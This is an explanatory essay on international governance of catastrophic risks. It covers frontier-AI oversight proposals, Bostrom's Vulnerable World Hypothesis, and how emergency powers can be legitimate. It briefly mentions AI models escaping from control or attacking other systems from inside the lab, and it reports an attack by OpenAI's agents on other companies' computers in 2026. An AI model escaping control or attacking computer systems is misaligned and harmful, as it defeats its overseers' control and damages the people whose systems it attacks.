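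Chips, unlike uranium, could be designed to work only with a licence that the owner has to renew, so an authority could switch them off after a breach. This would work much faster than sanctions. But few governments would want their economies to depend on chips that a foreign body could disable, and an attacker might learn to disable them as well.

An inspection agency could make very large training runs difficult to hide, which would be valuable if the greatest danger came from the largest models. It would be much worse at finding smaller projects and copied models.

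Some supporters of UN action want something weaker than an inspectorate. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed seven measures, including a scientific panel, regular talks, an exchange of standards and a small AI office. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, argues for this approach over a "cumbersome world regulator". It argues that rival powers could agree on common tests and incident reports without trusting each other's laboratories. It also calls for a formal voice for countries that may be harmed by frontier AI products but have no companies that make them. These measures transfer little authority, so they are easier to accept but could not stop a government or company that ignored them.

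### Who the current proposals would bind

| Proposal | Who is bound | Who checks | What happens on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agency for AI | States that join | International inspectors | Probably a report to the Security Council |
| Hardware verification | Chip owners in states that join | Inspectors, using chip records | Sanctions, or disabled chips if the design allows it |
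| UN Secretary-General's call | Nobody yet | An independent body, if states create one | Nothing specified |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies that signed, voluntarily | National authorities and outside evaluators | No penalty |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed, voluntarily | Internal and external auditors | No legal penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier AI developers | Independent organisations | The government could block a dangerous model |
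| MONITOR Act | Frontier AI developers | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier AI developers | Government evaluators inside companies | The government could block a model, and developers could be liable for harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | Outside evaluators registered with the government | The government could ask a judge to halt a model |

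#### The UN call and the Paris Call

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* quotes him as saying that "independent and credible oversight" should back it. AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that states could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Guterres also wants states to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

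Guterres's call for talks is not binding. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so someone else will have to lead the negotiations. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports Guterres's warning that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon belongs mainly to two countries and a few companies. A framework without those countries would not address most of the danger.

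Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued two weeks earlier, was more detailed. It states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China were not on the list.

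The companies promised to build in ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a common format and to share warnings about serious incidents. But they promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to obey safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a company in a country with weak standards would have little to obey.

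*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration has no deadlines or penalties and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks a means of enforcement. President Emmanuel Macron has since said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles in exchange for market access. Exclusion from markets would be a real penalty, much like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, if enough large markets adopted this condition.

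#### The American bills

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the voluntary White House Accord includes safety assessments by auditors from inside and outside the companies. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

Three bills in Congress would go further. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which had Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state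 rules. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because a model can escape or attack other systems while still in the laboratory. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. However, most of the bill's measures, though not emergency orders to halt a model, would take 18 months to come into effect. Several new generations of models could appear in that time.

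Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early draft that would make it much harder to stop a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

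These requirements protect developers from officials who act on weak evidence, but they are poorly suited to tail risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, far more than 50, yet the government's own evidence would show that the harm will probably never happen. A judge might reasonably doubt that Congress meant such a risk to count as foreseeable and near-term.

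Some US states already have binding rules. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. A New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws of this kind.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But they will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, and Trump has resisted rules that might slow the AI industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in AI safety but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

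An American law could make an international agreement easier, even though it could not govern a laboratory in China. The IAEA relies on national authorities to keep accounts of nuclear material, and an AI agency would need similar partners.

### Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Under all these international proposals, a state could refuse to take part. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that this freedom might one day be fatal. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to an EA Forum entry, the philosopher Bertrand Russell expressed an early version of the idea in a 1945 speech, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

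The argument for a central authority runs as follows:

1. If technology continues to develop, a discovery may make mass destruction easy or very tempting.
2. The present world order could not reliably prevent people or states from using it.
3. Milder remedies would not reliably prevent this either.
4. Therefore, civilisation may need much stronger policing and global governance to survive.

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

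#### Is there a black ball?

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have made the same discovery. Nobody could have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and a few people would have used the bomb. Nuclear bombs turned out to need rare materials, but nobody knew that before doing the research. A different kind of black ball could tempt normal governments to attack, for example a weapon that let whichever side struck first escape almost unharmed.

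The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage, and has seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also warns that people may reason badly about policy if they focus on unlikely, extreme cases. The lack of an observed trend is some evidence against a gradual increase in danger, but little evidence against a sudden dangerous discovery, since data on explosives from before 1945 would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

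In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that inventions are not drawn at random from an urn. New technologies build on existing ones, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous technologies and avoid that work. The proposal is useful, and scientists can sometimes see a danger ten years ahead, as they did with mirror life. But a detailed map would also help would-be attackers find dangerous technologies, and some states might refuse to avoid the dangerous areas.

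#### Could the present order cope?

Bostrom calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because states can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 worldwide.

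Threats of punishment would not stop people who were willing to die. Halving their number would cut the risk by much less than half. Suppose that a new weapon might need anything from one to 1,000 willing users to devastate civilisation, and that each of the three tenfold steps in that range is equally likely. Halving the number of willing users covers about 0.3 of one step, so it removes about 10% of the risk. If the range ran from one to a million, it would remove about 5%. Bostrom argues that stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe.

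Narrower controls might make a central authority unnecessary. For instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own the machines. Bostrom recommends starting with measures like this but argues that they cover only some dangers. Controls on uranium have helped to keep nuclear weapons out of private hands for eighty years, but they work only because a bomb needs a scarce ingredient.

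There is some evidence that officials share Bostrom's doubts about the present order. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants and members of civil society groups. They found widespread scepticism about existing arrangements, and several interviewees thought that reform usually had to wait for a disaster. The sample was small and began with the researchers' own contacts. The study also shows only that officials think current rules are weak, not that any measure milder than a central authority would fail.

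#### What the authority would do

To show how far prevention might have to go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, watching eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion annually. A global authority would ensure that every state ran such a system, since a state that refused could become a base for attackers. It would also have to prevent states from using destructive technology themselves, because watching citizens does not stop a government from starting a war.

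Even a very accurate system would flag many innocent people. Suppose it catches all 8,000 dangerous people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real threat. Bostrom suggests that after attacks had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter.

#### The danger of permanent tyranny

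The most serious objection is that such an authority could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Dictatorships have often fallen because they lost a war, their leaders fought over the succession, or their people saw that life was better elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours, and with total surveillance it could arrest opponents before they organised. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose work Nathan and Hyams contrast with Bostrom's, has argued for these reasons that world government could make totalitarianism much more durable.

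Even a small yearly risk of tyranny would add up. If a global authority had a 0.1% chance each year of being taken over by a tyrant, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63%. Humanity could rebuild after a catastrophe that killed 15% of people, but it might never recover from a permanent tyranny.

Bostrom accepts that this danger is real and offers several replies. Engineers could design the system to work only with the permission of several independent bodies, each seeing only the information it needed. States could also build it but leave it mostly switched off until a black ball appeared. And a system built carefully in calm times might prevent frightened governments from building a much worse one in a crisis.

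The last reply is the strongest, because governments often take new powers after an attack. The first two depend on later officials respecting the limits. Bostrom himself quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful if it fell into the wrong hands.

Ćirković adds that repression could create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, and doubling the number of such people would raise the risk only modestly by the calculation above. But surveillance that made the problem even slightly worse would have to be more reliable to compensate.

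Bostrom's best argument for acting early is that a dangerous method could spread online within days, while international agreements take years or decades, so a world that waited for clear proof could act too late. However, the same argument would apply in any year in which nobody had found a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. It could therefore justify a permanent loss of freedom to prevent a danger that might not exist. The case for partial measures is much better, because governments can track dangerous laboratory equipment, check the customers of biotechnology companies and protect whistleblowers without giving anyone control of the world.

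The hypothesis also leaves open how a global authority would come to power. Bostrom notes that, in theory, a single superpower would suffice if it were strong enough to impose an emergency plan on everyone else. He does not recommend this arrangement, in which the rest of the world would have no vote on the plan.

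## Speed against legitimacy in an emergency

A superpower that imposed an emergency plan on the world might prevent a catastrophe, but the people living under it could still question the superpower's right to impose it. The superpower would probably answer that there was no time to consult them. That is sometimes true, but a government that didn't want to consult anyone would give the same answer.

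### What gives someone the right to decide

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. An institution has the right if it is justified in making rules and trying to enforce them, and if other people have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on liking each rule. Someone who joins a club, for example, has agreed to follow rules they might have voted against.

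Buchanan and Keohane proposed a standard of legitimacy for bodies like the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. They set it below perfect justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. Their standard covers consent, fair procedure, competence and accountability, though not under those names.

They do not think the consent of governments is enough for legitimacy. A dictator can't pass on a right he doesn't have, and if every state had to agree, tyrannies could block anything. A poor democracy that joins the WTO because it can't afford to stay out has hardly made a free choice. An institution should normally have the continuing consent of democracies that respect people's rights, but even those governments tend to disregard foreigners. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risks, since most victims would be foreigners to whichever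 government made the decision.

Fair procedure means an institution follows its own rules, gives public reasons for its most important decisions and lets outsiders challenge them. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions, did not meet this standard. UN bodies did not follow the organisation's own accountability procedures, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates.

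Competence is comparative, so an institution's claim to rule weakens if a practical alternative would bring much greater benefits without serious injustice. Accountability requires a standard to meet, information about whether the institution has met it, and someone able to impose a penalty if it has not. It also matters who can impose the penalty. The World Bank, for example, has traditionally been very accountable to its biggest donors but not to the people its decisions affect.

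An institution must also not persistently violate basic human rights. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution could fail one or two of these conditions and still be legitimate if there were no workable alternative, if doing without it would be terrible, and if it seemed able and willing to correct its faults. A state that acted alone in an emergency could often claim to meet the first two of these three requirements, but it would have more trouble showing that it was able and willing to correct its faults if it answered to nobody outside its borders.

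### Illegal but legitimate

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 11 weeks to stop its forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The Swedish prime minister then set up an independent commission under the South African judge Richard Goldstone. Goldstone told a United Nations (2000) press briefing that the commission had unanimously found the bombing illegal, because the Security Council had not authorised it, but legitimate on political and moral grounds.

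Richard Falk, a member of the commission, blamed the veto for part of this gap between law and legitimacy. Russia and China resisted Council action, so other governments could either do nothing or appear to violate the UN Charter. Falk suggested that the permanent members, who still have their veto, could agree formally or informally not to use it during humanitarian catastrophes. The commission also listed 11 conditions for justified intervention and hoped that the General Assembly would adopt a declaration based on them.

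The verdict is a weak precedent for acting on a small probability. In Kosovo the abuses were already happening and the commission thought diplomacy had been exhausted, whereas a state that fears a foreign virus experiment has only an estimate of the risk. According to RFE/RL, the commission drew "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" from the war. There is also some reason to question the commission, because its two chairmen chose the other members, it set its own mandate, and Canada, whose aircraft had taken part in the bombing, helped pay for it.

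An action can also be legal without being legitimate. The scientists who made horsepox from synthetic DNA complied with Canadian rules, but nobody had consulted the people their published method might endanger.

### The argument for acting at once

The argument for speed runs as follows:

1. Until someone acts, the catastrophe could happen on any day.
2. Consulting the people affected would take weeks or years.
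3. Someone is able to remove the danger now.
4. The catastrophe would be so bad that even a small extra chance of it outweighs anything that consultation could achieve.
5. Therefore, whoever can act should do so without waiting.

Delay in responding to a laboratory leak can cause immediate harm. When an asteroid is due in eight years, delay instead uses up preparation time, and governments can work out how much of it they can spare.

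International coordination is often slow. Mineur and colleagues cite Denise Garcia's warning that diplomacy is too slow to keep up with changes such as the use of AI in military command. The National's *UN aid chief Tom Fletcher* (2026) describes the Security Council as nearly paralysed. But the Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree, as it did after the attacks of September 2001, so its main problem seems to be disagreement among them.

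The third premise is usually the most doubtful. Bombing Iran's nuclear sites destroyed equipment, but inspectors then lost track of the enriched uranium. The fourth premise leaves out the possibility that the emergency action itself could cause a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

Haste also makes mistakes more likely, especially just after a surprise attack, as the Yale law professor Ackerman (2004) explains in *The Emergency Constitution*. The security services would have stopped the attack if they had known who was planning it, so at first they almost certainly do not know who was responsible. Ackerman therefore expects early mass arrests to bring a "virtual certainty of massive error".

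Haste also makes people less willing to obey. Buchanan and Keohane point out that an institution may achieve little unless the people it gives orders to regard those orders as binding. Suppose an emergency halt to some virus research works only if 20 countries all enforce it. If each is 99% likely to do so, the chance that they all will is about 82%. If resentment at not being consulted lowers each country's likelihood to 95%, the chance falls to about 36%. This argument is weaker when one state can deal with the threat alone, as it might with an asteroid.

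A leader can invent or exaggerate an emergency. Ackerman observes that security services always describe threats as serious, in secret reports that outsiders can't check. Even if everyone is honest, the first state to declare an emergency will probably be the one that most overestimates the danger, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

### How long to consult

A simple calculation can show when consultation is worth the delay. Suppose that a government acting today has a 30% chance of making a mistake, and that consulting other countries would reduce this to 10%. A mistake costs 10. Until the government acts, there is a 0.1% chance each month of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. Consultation is worthwhile if

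(reduction in the chance of a mistake) × (cost of a mistake) > (monthly risk) × (months of delay) × (cost of the catastrophe)

The left side is 0.2 × 10, or 2, and the right side is 1 for every month of delay. The government should therefore be willing to wait up to two months for a consultation, but this limit changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Longest delay worth accepting |
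| --- | --- |
| No change | 2 months |
| A mistake costs 100, not 10 | 20 months |
| The monthly risk is 0.01%, not 0.1% | 20 months |
| The monthly risk is 1%, not 0.1% | 6 days |
| A temporary halt removes three quarters of the danger during the consultation | 8 months |

The limit is very sensitive to the monthly risk, which is often the number people know least about. Someone could raise the estimate of that risk to justify acting alone, or lower it to justify delay. Others should therefore be able to check the estimate, even if there is no time to check anything else.

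Consultation can become less useful the longer it lasts. Suppose that the first week would reduce the chance of a mistake from 30% to 15%, and the next three weeks would reduce it only to 10%. The first week would bring a benefit of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.25, while the next three would bring a benefit of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.75. The government should therefore consult for a week and then act.

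A temporary halt is often the best compromise, because a government or company can usually restart a project if the fear proves mistaken. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it stopped some training while investigating what its new model could do. Bombing a laboratory is much harder to reverse, so the case for consulting first is stronger.

Deadlock can be more dangerous than the time spent consulting. If the consultation has a 5% chance of ending in a quarrel that prevents any action for five years, this adds 0.05 × 60 months, or three months, to the expected delay. Even a one-month consultation would then be a bad idea. A deadline, or a vote that no single country can veto, would reduce this risk.

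In the calculation, consultation has value only as a way to avoid mistakes. People may also have a right to a say in whether someone puts them in danger, even if asking them would not change the decision. A government that accepted this would wait somewhat longer than the calculation implies.

### What governments have done with emergency powers

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) report in *Emergencies* that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2016, and that 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020 alone. There is therefore plenty of evidence about what happens when governments give themselves powers to act quickly, though most of it comes from disasters and conflicts within one country.

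In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that the more advantages a constitution gives the executive in an emergency, the more people die in natural disasters of similar severity. They had expected strong emergency powers to save lives. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The countries could also differ in ways the study did not measure, so the result doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths. But it gives no support to the idea that a less restricted government rescues more people.

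Emergency powers also seem to be bad for democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. In a revised version, *Autocratization by Decree*, the figure is 75%. These are relative increases, so the higher figure would raise a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year to 7%. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a democracy already in trouble is more likely to declare an emergency. The 2019 version acknowledges this and compares emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

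In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and found that 115, or about 13%, were unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common under autocrats. Among emergencies declared in response to domestic events, they were also more common where the constitution allowed emergencies for more reasons.

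Strict rules on formal emergencies can't prevent every abuse, since a leader may avoid declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how the Indian government used formal emergency powers in Jammu and Kashmir in 2018 and 2019, alongside presidential orders that together amounted to "undeclared rule by executive decree".

### Ackerman's rising majorities

One way to act both quickly and legitimately is to obtain consent in advance. States could agree now that named space agencies may deflect an asteroid under specified conditions, so nobody would need to vote when one appeared. But people can give permission in advance only for dangers they have thought of, and a vague permission can last too long. In September 2001 the US Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks and set no expiry date. Thirteen years later, the government relied on the same law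 to fight Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

Ackerman's proposal is for emergencies in which nobody has authorised action in advance. It lets the executive act immediately after a terrorist attack but makes the state of emergency harder to renew as time passes.

| Period | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- |
| First week, or two if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority of the legislature |
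| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each two months after that | 80% |

Ackerman expects almost any legislature to approve an emergency straight after an attack. Because each extension requires a larger majority, smaller and smaller minorities can end it. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use emergency powers carefully, and legislators who first supported the emergency can later vote against it without looking weak.

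The scheme would also give the president a reason to hide embarrassing facts. Ackerman therefore wants opposition parties to have a majority on the oversight committees, which would get immediate access to all documents. When the emergency ends, an inquiry led by the opposition would publish a report within a year.

Hungary shows how the rising majorities might help. According to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*, its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely on 30 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Orbán's alliance held 133 of the 199 seats, or about 67%. Under Ackerman's rules, it could have renewed the emergency alone while the threshold was 60%, but would have needed opposition votes once it rose to 70%, after four or five months. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version that stops at 60%. When Ackerman was writing, the governing party there held 266 of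 400 seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own.

Poland instead allows an emergency to last 90 days, with one extension of 60. Ackerman thinks a fixed limit invites governments to break the law if the danger outlasts it. But the rising majorities have a similar weakness. A minority of just over 20% could end measures that were still necessary, perhaps because people had grown tired of them.

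Other scholars objected to the whole approach. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, distrusted talk of setting the Constitution aside in emergencies. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, thought that the proposal overlooked a moral problem. It would let the government detain people on suspicion. This would violate the rights of many innocent people, as Ackerman admits, and a larger majority wouldn't make it any fairer to them.

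The proposal also needs a different trigger to cover catastrophes that have never happened. Ackerman would allow a state of emergency only after an actual attack, because everyone can see an attack, whereas a leader can always claim that one is coming. For an engineered pandemic, waiting until it begins may be too late. A finding by independent scientists could serve as the trigger instead. It would be easier to dispute than an actual attack, but much harder for one leader to invent than a threat.

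The idea might work better between states than inside them. In a General Assembly vote of all 193 UN members, a simple majority is 97 states, and the highest level, 80%, is 155. Ending an emergency measure at that level would therefore take 39 states, whereas a single permanent member can block one in the Security Council. Governments would first have to give the Assembly the power to issue binding orders.

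### The Security Council as a lawmaker

The UN Security Council has the power to make general laws that bind every country, and has used it. On 28 September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on the United States, it required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. In April 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Negotiating a treaty on either subject could have taken years, and some states would never have joined.

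The Security Council made these laws quickly because 15 governments were deciding for about 190. The laws also had no expiry date. The five permanent members all feared terrorism and gave up little by acting against it. A binding limit on frontier AI would be different because the United States and China could each veto rules that restricted their own companies.

The Council's blacklists of suspected terrorists show what can go wrong when speed comes first. In October 2001 its sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to a list of people whose money every country had to freeze. Kadi had no chance to see or answer the evidence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the European Union had violated his rights by freezing his assets, but he stayed on the UN list until 2012.

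At first, any member of the committee could keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal. In 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson to review complaints. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name normally comes off unless the whole committee agrees within 60 days to keep it. An expiry date has much the same effect, because a measure ends if the committee can't agree to renew it. The review made the system fairer, but Kadi had already spent years under sanctions.

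Reviewing a decision afterwards is a poor substitute for consulting others beforehand when the first mistake could be irreversible. The prospect of review can still discourage careless claims, which is also the aim of Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for judging preventive attacks.

### The UN emergency platform

In September 2021 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for global crises too complex for any one agency. The United Nations described it as a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and charities, rather than a permanent body. Under the original proposal, the platform would start automatically in any sufficiently large crisis.

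*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) traces how governments weakened the proposal for an emergency platform. By 2023 it no longer included an automatic trigger. Instead, the Secretary-General would consult others and then decide whether to activate the platform, based on how severe, widespread and complex the crisis was and whether existing arrangements could cope. Some critics wanted fixed numerical thresholds to keep politics out of this decision. Others suspected that a crisis would count as global only when it hurt rich countries.

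Sovereignty was another worry, and a July 2024 draft added "national ownership and consent" to the guiding principles and stated that a platform would not interfere with the Security Council. The August draft changed the Secretary-General's role from "coordinate" to "promote the coordination" of the whole multilateral system, and required the Secretary-General to submit the procedures for governments to consider. Critics also asked for a clear end date for each platform and a report to the General Assembly afterwards, safeguards much like Ackerman's.

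The final agreement that governments adopted that September was weaker still. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, they asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, within existing powers. By mid-2025 officials had formed an internal team and written a short paper. Regroup Playbook's *The Secretary-General's Inbox*, an agenda for Guterres's successor, still calls the platform a proposal.

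Even the original platform would have had no power to give orders and no money of its own. It was meant to manage the effects of a shock that had already happened, so it might have shared vaccines more fairly in a pandemic but could not have stopped a dangerous experiment. Governments would not accept even this much in calm conditions, so they seem very unlikely to approve an international body with real emergency powers before they are frightened.

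### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only when a crisis makes the consequences of inaction too great to ignore. Several of the officials and campaigners Nathan and Hyams interviewed had a similar view of reform in general.

Governments have sometimes reached agreements within months of a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. By the following August they had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later governments adopted two conventions, one on giving early warning of nuclear accidents and one on helping countries where they occur.

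A crisis does not always lead governments to agree quickly. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet WHO members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, after the United States had announced that it was leaving the organisation. The attack by OpenAI's agents on other companies' computers in 2026 led to essays, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord, but no binding international rules. Crises that led to agreements are also easier to remember than those that did not.

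Governments may write bad rules in a panic. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which greatly expanded government surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Ackerman feared a cycle in which each attack leads to harsher laws, which fail to prevent the next attack. After an AI disaster, a frightened public might similarly accept the kind of global surveillance that Bostrom imagined. Governments might also prepare only for a repeat of what had just happened. For example, a serious cyberattack might lead to strict rules on hacking and none on biological weapons.

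The quick response to Chernobyl suggests a way to reduce these dangers. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents and providing help in 1984 and 1985, and negotiators built on them in 1986. Governments had shown little interest in making such rules binding before the explosion, but the guidelines were ready when they changed their minds. Officials could likewise draft AI rules on incident reports, inspections and temporary halts now, while there is time to consult countries that have no AI companies of their own. Each rule could expire on a set date unless renewed, with each renewal requiring a larger majority than the last.

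Such drafts would be useful only if a smaller disaster came first. Chernobyl frightened governments and left them able to negotiate, but they might not be able to after the first serious accident with an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI system.
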